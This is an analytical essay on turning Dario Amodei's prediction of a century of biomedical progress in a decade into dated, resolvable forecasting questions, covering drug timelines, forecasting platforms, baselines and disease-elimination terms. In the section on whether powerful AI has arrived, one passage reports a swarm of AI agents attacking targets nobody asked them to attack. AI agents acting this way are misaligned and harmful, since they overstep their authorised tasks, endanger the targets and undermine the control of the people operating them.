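# Turning claims of a century of biomedical progress in a decade into milestones that can be checked

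## The claim, and how a forecasting question is settled

A compression claim is a prediction that artificial intelligence will deliver many decades' worth of ordinary biomedical progress within a few years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and previously worked in biology and neuroscience, made a prominent one in October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years, and called the result the "compressed 21st century".

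No statistical office measures biomedical progress in years, so a claim of a century of progress in a decade has to be broken into milestones before anyone can check it. A milestone is a stated event or threshold, with a date and a source, that someone can judge reached or not reached. Milestones can include cures for diseases, gains in life expectancy, drug approvals and discoveries by AI systems.

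Amodei's 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" arrives, not in 2024. By "powerful AI" he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

### The argument for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei starts his argument by estimating that biologists make perhaps one major enabling discovery a year, and that these discoveries "arguably" drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes in living organisms; genome sequencing; optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T, a therapy in which doctors take immune cells out of the body and reprogram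 them to attack a target such as a cancer. A few are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

He then claims that many more talented researchers, which powerful AI would supply, could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. As historical evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists first noticed the CRISPR sequences in bacterial DNA in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to develop a general gene-editing tool. Successful projects were often scrappy side efforts, so money alone doesn't explain them. And since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue a lot of them at once. This evidence is suggestive, but Amodei gives no count to support "one a year" or "more than half",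 and he picked the examples himself.

Ten times the usual rate, sustained for 5 to 10 years, gives 50 to 100 years' worth of enabling discoveries. To conclude that medicine would advance by the same amount, Amodei also assumes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries. The result depends heavily on this premise. Suppose that enabling discoveries account for half of progress, that the two halves add up, and that only the first half speeds up tenfold. Total progress then runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the old rate, and ten years bring 55 years' worth of progress instead of 100.

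Biologists commonly object to such hopes that AI can analyze data better but cannot produce more data or cleaner data. Amodei replies that this misunderstands his idea, which is a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. If powerful AI meets his definition, that reply seems to answer the objection, but biological processes in cells and animals would still run at the same speed.

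Amodei accepts this, which is why he expects 100 years of progress in 10 years but not in 1. Some discoveries need earlier ones first. Experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic. He argues that fitting a century into one year would require too many things to go right on the first attempt, from animal experiments to the design of new microscopes. But he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. So he expects a delay before results arrive, but no fixed limit on how many can arrive together afterwards. Little progress in the first year or two would therefore be weak evidence against his claim.

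### From laboratory to approval

The longest delay falls after the discovery, when a possible drug has to prove itself in people. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell, and the FDA's *For Patients* page divides the path into five steps:

1. **Discovery.** Researchers in a laboratory find a promising target in the body and a molecule that acts on it.
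2. **Preclinical research.** They test the candidate in the laboratory and in animals to answer basic questions about safety.
3. **Clinical research.** Doctors test it in people. Phase 1 trials are mainly about safety and dose, Phase 2 trials look for signs of effect, and Phase 3 trials look for proof of effect in large groups.
4. **FDA review.** The agency examines all the data and approves the drug or turns it down.
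5. **Safety monitoring.** The agency watches for problems once the drug is on sale.

Between the second step and the third, the developer must file an Investigational New Drug application to begin human trials. The FDA has 30 days to review it, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a University of Florida guide. Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* puts the average time from early laboratory discovery to approval at about 8.5 years.

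At that average pace, a drug that an AI system discovered on the first day of a window of 5 to 10 years would be approved in the middle of the ninth year. A five-year window would have closed long before. A count of new approvals therefore measures the speed of trials at least as much as the speed of discovery.

Amodei expects trials to speed up too. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug, he writes, extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit and weigh it against the harm. When a drug works very well, a smaller trial can show it and regulators move faster. For example, mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months. He assumes a drug will take about one year from end to end, and "a few tries". But the vaccines were a favorable case, because COVID-19 was spreading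 so fast that a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people showed up within months. For aging, which plays out over decades, Amodei puts his hopes in better cell and animal models, or simulations, and in biological markers that would let researchers see an effect early.

### What Amodei expects

The essay lists what the compressed century might bring in biology, and its neuroscience section extends the list to mental illness. The table stays close to the essay's wording.

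| Area | What Amodei expects | Exceptions and doubts he states |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Fast-evolving strains may hold out; eradication everywhere depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Elimination of most cancer; reductions of 95% or more in mortality and incidence "seem possible" | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
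| Genetic disease | Very effective prevention and effective cures | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may come last |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Other ailments (diabetes, obesity, heart disease, autoimmune disease and more) | Improved treatment of most | None |
| Biological freedom | Weight, appearance, reproduction and other processes fully under people's control | Equal access around the world is an open question |
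| Lifespan | Doubling, to 150 | Nobody may be able to tell within the 5 to 10 years |
| Mental illness | Most can probably be cured | "Structural" conditions, such as psychopathy, may be harder |

Amodei warns that he drew up the list without a rigorous method and expects many of its details to turn out wrong. He offers it to convey how radical a change he expects, and elsewhere in the essay he suggests that a group of domain experts should write a better version. It would therefore be unfair to hold him to each row. Still, the rows are what people have to work with, and some are much closer to being checkable than others. The rows on cancer and lifespan include numbers, but "improved treatment of most" other ailments would be true of almost any decade since the discovery of insulin, with or without AI.

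### The parts of a forecasting question

People who run forecasting contests have settled on a common form of question to deal with loose predictions. Each question specifies an event, a date and a source of information. A resolver, which can be a person, panel or body, declares the outcome by applying written rules called the resolution criteria.

Most problems with forecasting questions come from ambiguity in ordinary words. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for people who put questions to AI forecasters, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, and "expand" might mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying the first paying passenger. These events could be months apart, so two forecasters who agree about Waymo's plans might still give very different probabilities.

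*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, one of the main forecasting platforms, tells writers to define their terms, pick an authoritative source that will still exist when the question resolves, provide for the case where it doesn't, and think through borderline outcomes. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. In biomedicine, this rule favors questions that a published number can settle over questions like whether doctors can now cure schizophrenia, unless the platform judges them important enough to justify the effort.

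The guidelines also recommend the "clairvoyance test" from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. The writer imagines giving the question to someone who can see the future, and checks whether that person could say definitively if the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails the test, because someone who could see 2050 perfectly would still have to decide what counts as decline. Metaculus advises replacing such a question with several narrower ones, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies by size, or whether its public debt will pass 200% of GDP. "A century of biomedical progress" fails for the same reason, and can likewise be replaced with a list of milestones.

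The answer to a forecasting question can be yes or no, a date, or a number. If the criteria turn out not to fit what happened, the resolver can annul the question, which means closing it without an outcome. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because if two careful readers interpret them differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus also hosts conditional questions, which count only if another stated event happens first. Amodei's prediction is conditional in this way, since it concerns only the years after powerful AI arrives.

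In June 2025, the drug company Roche asked forecasters on Good Judgment Open (2025) how many new drug candidates Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, would have announced by 30 September 2025 as having entered an FDA-registered Phase 3 trial and as identified with its AI platforms. The question specifies a count and an exact date. It relies on Insilico's own announcements to establish whether AI found the drug, which makes it easier to resolve but somewhat favors the company. Another Roche question on Good Judgment Open concerned takeovers of "AI-centered" drug startups. To qualify, a firm had to describe itself as primarily using AI to identify new drug candidates and have been founded in 2019 or later. Both tests are quick to apply, but they exclude Insilico, which was founded in 2014.

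### Where people ask these questions

The platforms differ mainly in what forecasters stake and in who decides the outcome.

On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities directly and earn scores for accuracy. The platform combines their forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve public questions.

Manifold is a play-money prediction market where anyone can create a question. The creator normally decides the outcome, although moderators can overturn a decision in exceptional cases. The platform's founders defended this arrangement in *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, arguing that strict criteria push people toward narrow questions that are easy to settle instead of the ones they want answered. The same worry applies to biomedical milestones, since what health agencies count every year may not be what Amodei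 was talking about.

Good Judgment Open is a continuous online tournament that grew out of geopolitical forecasting. Good Judgment Inc., which runs it, recruits the most accurate participants as "superforecasters".

On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders use real money to buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes 2026 as the year prediction markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry.

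The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a survey rather than an open platform. The Forecasting Research Institute has run it since June 2025, asking five or six questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three rounds, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public took part. For a yes-or-no event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they typically give a middle estimate, a low value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

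LEAP's organizers write resolution criteria even for questions about 2040, partly so that panelists all answer the same question and partly to reward accuracy later. They use scoring rules under which forecasters do best by reporting their honest probabilities. The best known such rule is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. Murphy and colleagues recruited their experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy, rather than from biology or medicine, so LEAP's expert forecasts about drugs come mostly from people who know AI.

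### "Elimination of most cancer" as a question

The cancer row of Amodei's list is among the easier ones to convert, because he attached a figure to it and because governments count cancer deaths every year. Suppose that powerful AI arrives in 2026, the earliest year he named, and give him the full ten years. A question might then run:

> Will the age-adjusted US cancer death rate for 2036 be at least 95% below the 2026 rate, according to figures the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes by the end of 2038?

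An administrator could settle this question in a few minutes. "Age-adjusted" means that statisticians hold the mix of ages constant, so that an older population does not by itself raise the rate. Writing the question required several decisions that Amodei never made. It covers only one rich country, and it counts only deaths, although he also mentioned incidence. It would therefore resolve yes if just as many people got cancer but doctors cured nearly all of them. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question misaligned when its wording diverges from its intent, but allows that a stand-in can be fine if it carries enough information about what people care about. Cancer deaths probably meet that standard.

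The 95% threshold is harder to defend. Amodei supports his forecast by noting that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, the rate would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. On the trend he cites, the threshold therefore requires more than the century of progress he predicted, although "most" ordinarily means only more than half. If the death rate fell by 80% in ten years, compared with 18% on the old trend, the question above would resolve no. A question about the size of the fall would at least record the 80%, but someone would still have to decide how large a fall would fulfill the prediction.

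## Fixing the start date, the baseline and the stage of progress

The cancer question above was based on the assumptions that powerful AI arrives in 2026, that the death rate would otherwise fall by about 2% a year, and that deaths are the right thing to count. Someone else could reasonably disagree with each assumption, and the same medical history might then count as a failure of Amodei's prediction rather than a success. So it makes sense to settle the start date, the baseline and the stage of progress before writing milestones.

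### Has powerful AI arrived?

Amodei starts the clock when an AI system has six properties. By late 2026 the evidence for them was uneven.

The most demanding property is that the AI be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Amodei's examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult codebases from scratch. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with its AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof fills more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026), and comes with millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community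 has verified the proof. A strict resolver could still ask how much Alpöge contributed, since the definition describes what the AI can do.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answer. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said his one remaining fundamental doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR. But CRISPR is his model for the discoveries that are supposed to drive the compressed century. The Riemann proof therefore goes a long way toward meeting the definition, but it leaves open whether AI can make the kind of discovery that matters most for medicine.

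The AI must also use a computer (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet) better than the most capable humans. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months, but that reliability was still limiting deployment.

The AI also has to carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, as a smart employee would. This looks close in programming. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Patel objected that a human employee keeps improving over months on the job, whereas the models he uses to pick clips from transcripts do "a seven-out-of-ten job" and don't improve. Amodei thought that developers might solve this within a year or two, and that they might get most of the way to powerful AI without solving it.

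The fourth property is the loosest. The AI needs no body but must be able to control laboratory equipment through a computer. One robot in one laboratory would meet the literal requirement, although a century of progress in biology in a decade would take far more.

Fifth, the hardware that trained the model must be able to run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei expected computing clusters of that size by about 2027. Outsiders could only estimate the number of copies unless the companies published it.

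Finally, the copies must be able to work separately or together. The clearest evidence of this comes from an incident described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. This is a kind of collaboration, and Amodei's definition does not require the copies to collaborate on the task they were given, although a drug program would.

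A resolver could defend "not yet" by requiring all six properties, or "nearly" or even "yes" by reading them generously. In 2026, Amodei mostly put the arrival of powerful AI in the near future. In January he repeated the 2024 definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further. In February he told Patel, "We don't have that now. That is very clear." He gave about even odds that it would come within one to three years, and 90% that it would come within ten. In June he thought it likely if AI kept improving with computing power for another "year or two". Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that the leaders of AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, but that most of LEAP's experts rejected such short timelines.

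The deadlines move with the date:

| Powerful AI dated to | Five years end in | Ten years end in | Why someone might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2031 | 2036 | The earliest year Amodei named in 2024 |
| 2028 | 2033 | 2038 | The far end of his "year or two" from June 2026 |
| Never | No deadline | No deadline | Some skeptics doubt that anyone will ever build it |

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". This sentence counts from the present and doesn't mention the arrival of powerful AI, though its deadlines match those for a 2026 start. He may have thought arrival was imminent, or he may have been writing loosely in an essay about something else. "Could" is also weaker than a prediction, and a question based on this sentence would test a different claim from the one in the 2024 essay.

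Politics may also move the date. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", and he proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself. If such limits delayed powerful AI from 2028 to 2030, the ten-year deadline would move to 2040, even though his views on biology hadn't changed.

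### Why the claim cannot fail without a start date

The prediction is that if powerful AI arrives at time T, medicine will reach the milestone by T + 10 years. It can be shown to be false only if at least ten years have passed since T and medicine has still not reached the milestone. Until someone fixes T, a defender can avoid that result by choosing a later date.

Suppose cancer is still common in 2040. A critic who dates powerful AI to 2026 concludes that the prediction failed in 2036. A defender replies that the systems of 2026 weren't good enough at biology and that powerful AI arrived in 2032, so the prediction has until 2042. In 2042 the defender can move the date again. The defender can even cite the lack of cures as evidence for the later date, by arguing that powerful AI would have produced them. Amodei told Patel that if powerful AI existed, everyone in Washington would know it.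 That is probably true, but it doesn't help settle the start date, because a wave of cures is one of the ways they would know.

A critic can also start the clock at an early system that only partly qualifies, then declare failure too soon. A defender can choose a late date and ignore the AI-assisted research that came before it, which makes a long run of progress look as if it happened in a short window. This second problem is hard to avoid entirely. Amodei describes AI progress as "soft, smooth exponentials", and any start date on a smooth curve is somewhat arbitrary.

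The simplest remedy is to write a calendar date into the question, as the cancer question did. Anyone can check a calendar date, but a "no" might mean only that AI came late. A writer can instead name a judge in advance and accept whatever date the judge declares, or use a measurable trigger such as a score on a computer-use test. A trigger is quick to check but covers only one of the six properties. In each case, the question should also specify whether the period starts when a company has the system internally or when outside biologists can use it. In the interview, Amodei said "when that AI first exists in the lab", which could be months before outside biologists have access.

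### The progress that nobody will observe

Once the start date is settled, a question writer has to define "50 to 100 years" of progress. Amodei compares what AI-enabled medicine will do with what human biologists would have done by themselves, which nobody will be able to observe if powerful AI arrives. The question writer therefore needs a substitute baseline. Amodei's essay suggests using the record of the 20th century, an extrapolation from the first two decades of the 21st, or an estimate of what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring.

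Extrapolating a trend is the easiest method to check, but also the easiest to skew, because the result depends on the start date and on how the gain is measured. Amodei notes that life expectancy went from about 40 to about 75 over the 20th century and treats another doubling, to 150, as "on trend". Treating the same century as a gain of 35 years, and adding that to the current US figure of 79, gives 114. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. At that pace a century adds only 17 years, for a total of 96. So "a century of progress" in lifespan could mean 17 extra years or 71. Amodei concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, which can't be repeated, so his own reading seems the hardest to justify.

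Trends also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. GLP-1 drugs, which Amodei credits with huge progress against obesity and diabetes, were on the market before he wrote. If they keep cutting deaths through the 2030s, comparing those years with the trend from before the drugs would overstate the effect of powerful AI. Fitting the trend to the most recent years would fix that but understate AI's effect, because those years already include some help from AI.

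A second substitute is to ask people in advance what they expect. LEAP's tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, did something close to this by asking panelists to forecast health outcomes under both slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. For 2050, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from these diseases if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

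The slow forecast can serve as a baseline for measuring the speed-up in the rapid scenario. In the slow forecast, deaths fall from 2.5 to 1.65 million in 27 years, or about 1.5% a year. At that rate they would take about 105 years to reach 500,000. The rapid scenario gets there in 27, which is nearly four times as fast but well short of Amodei's tenfold speed-up. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. If deaths fall by the same number each year instead of the same percentage, the slow forecast would take about 64 years to reach 500,000, making the rapid scenario only a bit more than twice as fast.

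There are further reasons to distrust LEAP's slow forecast as a baseline. It assumes that AI plateaus near its current level, so researchers go on using today's AI, which is already more than Amodei's unaided biologists had. Forecasts can also be badly out of date within a year or two. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that include the Riemann hypothesis. A 60% forecast isn't wrong when the event happens, but this one gave little indication that the proof would come in 2026. Forecasts of medicine without much AI might hold up better because they concern slower developments, but nobody can confirm that if AI progress turns out to be rapid.

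"10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" counts discoveries instead of relying on trends. Amodei estimates one major discovery a year, so sixty would be sixty years' worth, which is within his range. But deciding which discoveries to count is hard. Biologists took decades to recognize what CRISPR could be used for, so a panel meeting in 2036 might overlook the most important discovery of 2033. Ten CRISPRs may also be worth less than ten times one CRISPR, because if they all edit genes, each adds less than the one before. Ten tools for different purposes could be worth more. The phrase conveys the scale of ambition well, but I would struggle to find a resolver willing to apply it.

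None of these three substitutes shows what progress the missing century would have brought. A trend seems the best choice for quantities that governments already measure, provided that the writer states the years, the curve and the resulting number in the question before the window opens. Otherwise, people could choose the baseline that suits the result.

### Four dates for one cure

Even with a fixed start and baseline, a cure arrives in stages. Someone discovers it, doctors prove that it works in patients, a regulator approves it, and eventually fewer people are ill. Amodei separated similar stages when he told Patel that the arrival of powerful AI is "the starting gun", and that biological discovery, manufacturing, regulation and getting the cure to everyone have to follow. He said COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate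 polio, though a vaccine has existed for 50 years.

Suppose powerful AI arrives on 1 January 2028 and starts work that day on a drug that turns out to cure a common cancer. The five-year mark would fall at the end of 2032, and the ten-year mark at the end of 2037.

If the drug takes about one year from start to finish, as Amodei assumes, it wins approval around January 2029. Santoro (2026), an article on the economics of AI drug discovery, gives today's average for all of development as ten to fifteen years. The early work, from choosing a target in the body to having a candidate ready for its first safety tests, has traditionally taken four to six of those years. Insilico Medicine reports doing that work in about eighteen months with AI. The table uses the middle of each range, and its last column combines Insilico's time for the early work with today's average time for the rest.

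| Stage | Amodei's one year | Today's averages | AI-speed discovery, today's trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: a candidate is ready for safety tests | Mid-2028 | January 2033 | July 2029 |
| Proof: Phase 3 succeeds | Late 2028 | Mid-2039 | January 2036 |
| Approval | January 2029 | Mid-2040 | January 2037 |
| Better health: the drug reaches most patients | Mid-2030 | January 2042 | Mid-2038 |

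Some of these dates are based on guesses. Amodei doesn't break down his one year, so the dates within 2028 are illustrative. The other columns include a year between the end of Phase 3 and approval. Every column includes eighteen months for the drug to reach patients, as with the COVID-19 vaccines, which is optimistic outside a pandemic. With Friends of Cancer Research's shorter average of 8.5 years, approval under today's conditions would come earlier, in mid-2036.

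In the last column, the answer for the same drug depends entirely on the stage chosen. A question about discovery resolves yes within five years, and a question about approval resolves yes a year before the ten-year deadline. A question about patients' health misses that deadline by about six months.

The table also assumes that the first attempt works, but Amodei allows for "a few tries". Three one-year tries in a row would still bring approval by January 2031, whereas at today's average of twelve and a half years, a second try started after the first failed would run past 2050. His argument therefore depends on many attempts at once as well as fast ones. But many attempts could also cause delays. Amodei told Patel he worried that AI would produce candidates faster than regulators could process them, and that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up".

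Early stages of progress can be measured sooner, but they are weaker evidence that anyone is better off. Santoro found that AI had transformed the search for molecules but had not yet produced an approved medicine, and that AI-designed drugs did no better than others in Phase 2. A list made up only of discoveries could therefore suggest great progress when patient care had not changed. Death rates, at the last stage, measure what people care about, but for the first several years after the start date they will mostly reflect drugs that researchers found before it. Using them to judge Amodei's claim in the early 2030s would blame or credit it for the results of earlier research.

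His own wording doesn't settle which stage of progress to measure. "Elimination of most cancer", with falls in mortality and incidence, clearly refers to the health of the population, but "effective cures" for genetic disease could mean approval or even a successful trial. A sensible compromise is to ask about the same disease at two stages, with the earlier one as a warning signal. The baseline should match the stage, so that discoveries are compared with the past rate of discoveries and changes in deaths with the past fall in deaths.

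### Making arrival a condition

Conditional questions let people forecast without first agreeing on when powerful AI will arrive. LEAP makes some of its questions conditional on three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI plateaus near its level when the survey went out. The rapid scenario comes closest to some of the AI company leaders' claims, and the moderate scenario lies between the two.

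To settle who would judge the outcome, Murphy and colleagues asked which scenario the average LEAP panelist will say in 2030 is closest to reality. In 2025 the average expert put 28% on slow and 23% on rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The meaning of the 23% figure was later disputed. The researchers averaged the answers instead of taking medians so that the three probabilities would add up to 100%.

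Splitting the forecast this way separates doubt about AI progress from doubt about what AI can do for medicine. A hypothetical forecaster might give a cancer milestone a 40% chance after rapid progress, 5% after moderate and 1% after slow. With LEAP's probabilities for the scenarios, the overall chance is 0.23 × 40% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.28 × 1%, or about 12%. Most of this forecaster's doubt is about whether AI progress will be rapid, and Amodei's prediction assumes powerful AI. Someone who saw only the 12% might mistake the forecaster for a firm skeptic about AI and medicine.

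If the panel decides in 2030 that progress was moderate, the resolver annuls every question that depended on slow or rapid progress, and those forecasts earn no score. This is fair, since nobody can check a forecast about a world that didn't happen, but it weakens the incentive to think hard. A forecaster who puts 23% on the rapid scenario expects a 77% chance that the forecasts made for it will be annulled. Nor can anyone confirm the gap between two scenarios. The median expert's forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would prevent about 1.1 million deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050, but at most one of the two death tolls behind that figure can ever be compared with the actual toll. AI also need not have caused the whole gap, because a world with rapid AI progress might differ from a slow one in other ways, such as having been richer or more peaceful to begin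 with.

LEAP's condition also only roughly matches Amodei's. Panelists choose the closest of three descriptions, so they could vote for "rapid" without thinking that all six of his properties hold. If powerful AI arrived in 2031, the panel might already have voted for "moderate", and the resolver would annul the rapid forecasts just as Amodei's ten-year period began. The survey's headline health forecasts are also for 2050 and 2100, whereas a ten-year window that opened by 2030 would close by 2040. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years, far short of a doubling.

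A question writer could keep LEAP's condition and bring the deadline forward. The cancer question from the previous section might become:

> If the average LEAP panelist says in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid, by what percentage will the age-adjusted US cancer death rate for 2040 be below the rate for 2030, according to figures the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes by the end of 2042?

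With a baseline fall of 2% a year, an 18% fall in the death rate over the decade would mean no speed-up, 64% would mean half a century's progress, and 87% a full century's. Only advances that reach patients in time to lower the death rate by 2040 count, which makes the question a hard test for any drug that goes through trials at today's pace. If the panel votes for "moderate" in 2030, the resolver annuls the question, whatever happens to cancer over the following ten years.

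## Writing targets for curing and eliminating disease

Question writers need to distinguish between "cure", "prevent", "manage", "control", "eliminate" and "eradicate", which people who predict the end of disease use almost interchangeably. For example, Yassin (2024) describes tuberculosis as preventable and curable, with effective drugs available worldwide, yet it killed 1.3 million people in 2022. A question about whether doctors can cure tuberculosis would resolve yes today, but one about whether the world has eliminated it would resolve no.

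### Curing patients and eliminating diseases

The terms "cure", "prevent" and "manage" apply to individual people. A cure ends an illness, so the patient needs no further treatment. Prevention means the person never gets ill. Managing a disease keeps a patient reasonably well with continuing treatment, as daily drugs do for people with HIV.

The other three words are about populations, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has definitions for them. WHO's *Generic Framework for Control, Elimination and Eradication of Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2016) distinguishes five outcomes, including two kinds of elimination:

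| Term | Meaning | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate efforts reduce cases, illness or deaths to a locally acceptable level, and have to continue | No formal review |
| Elimination as a public health problem | A country meets measurable targets that WHO has set for the disease | A regional review group |
| Elimination of transmission | New infections fall to zero in a defined area, with minimal risk of return | An international review group |
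| Eradication | Infections fall to zero permanently and worldwide, with no risk of return | An international commission |
| Extinction | The pathogen no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No formal review |

The last column gives question writers an existing way to resolve a question, but it is slow. A country applies by sending WHO a dossier, and the reviewers then have up to a year to accept the claim or postpone a decision. A question about elimination by 2035 should therefore specify whether WHO must also have confirmed the elimination by then. Either kind of elimination can be reversed if the disease comes back, so the question should also say how it resolves if a country gains the status in 2033 and loses it in 2034.

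"Elimination as a public health problem" is the term most likely to mislead, because it allows the disease to continue. For cervical cancer, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) gives a target of fewer than 4 new cases a year per 100,000 women, which a country with 50 million women could meet with almost 2,000 new cases a year. The Carter Center, which runs disease eradication programs, notes that the threshold for no longer being "a public health problem" is arbitrary. In a report published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a conference working group suggested that health workers consider dropping the word "elimination", partly because many languages don't distinguish it from eradication.

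Amodei's "elimination of most cancer" could come true by the standard for cervical cancer while many people still got cancer. In everyday English, "elimination" suggests that cancer has nearly disappeared. His figure of 95% is a much more useful target than the word "elimination".

### Promises to cure all disease

In September 2016 Priscilla Chan, a pediatrician, and her husband Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company now called Meta, committed $3 billion over ten years to medical research. In *Supporting Scientific Research to Cure, Prevent, or Manage All Diseases*, Zuckerberg (2016) asked whether they could help scientists do this "within our children's lifetime". Including "manage" makes the goal much easier to reach. According to BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg And Priscilla Chan Want to Basically End Disease By 2100*, Chan said the goal didn't mean "that no one will ever get sick", but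 that people would get sick much less and doctors could treat an illness or at least manage it as an ongoing condition.

By November 2025, the founders' wording of the goal no longer included "manage". Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the original goal was to help scientists "cure or prevent all diseases this century", and that AI might make this possible "much sooner". Zuckerberg and Chan used the same words in *An update from our founders*. But Biohub, the research organization they fund, still gave the 2016 mission as "cure, prevent or manage" in *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*. If a yearly injection kept everyone with HIV healthy in 2100, that would meet only the version of the goal that includes "manage".

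The newer statement is a compression claim without a number, because "much sooner" than the old date of 2100 is not a specific year. If "much sooner" meant 2050, AI would compress the 75 years that remained in 2025 into 25. That threefold speed-up would be remarkable, but far less than Amodei's tenfold.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and runs the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, has given a shorter deadline but hedged it more. Dattani and Trefethen, who host a podcast about medical innovation, quote him as saying in 2025 that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", and that this was "within reach, maybe within the next decade or so". CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* also reports that he thinks the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. A goal can be within reach for a long time without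 being achieved, so a decade with no cures wouldn't strictly prove him wrong.

His later statements are even harder to test. *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?* reports that he spoke of "one day solving all disease" at Google's developer conference in May 2026. He gave no date, and "solving" has no medical definition. In an August message to colleagues, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he wrote that AI should "help finally cure diseases like cancer". That goal is narrower but also undated.

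It's also unclear how much of the work Hassabis expects to finish within a decade. He told CBS that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or weeks. In *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)* (Nickson, 2026), he said that researchers would still have to test the result in clinical trials. Nickson points out that if the search takes weeks but the testing still takes ten years, the cure is still ten years away. A question based on Hassabis's claim would have to specify whether every disease needs a candidate cure or a proven one.

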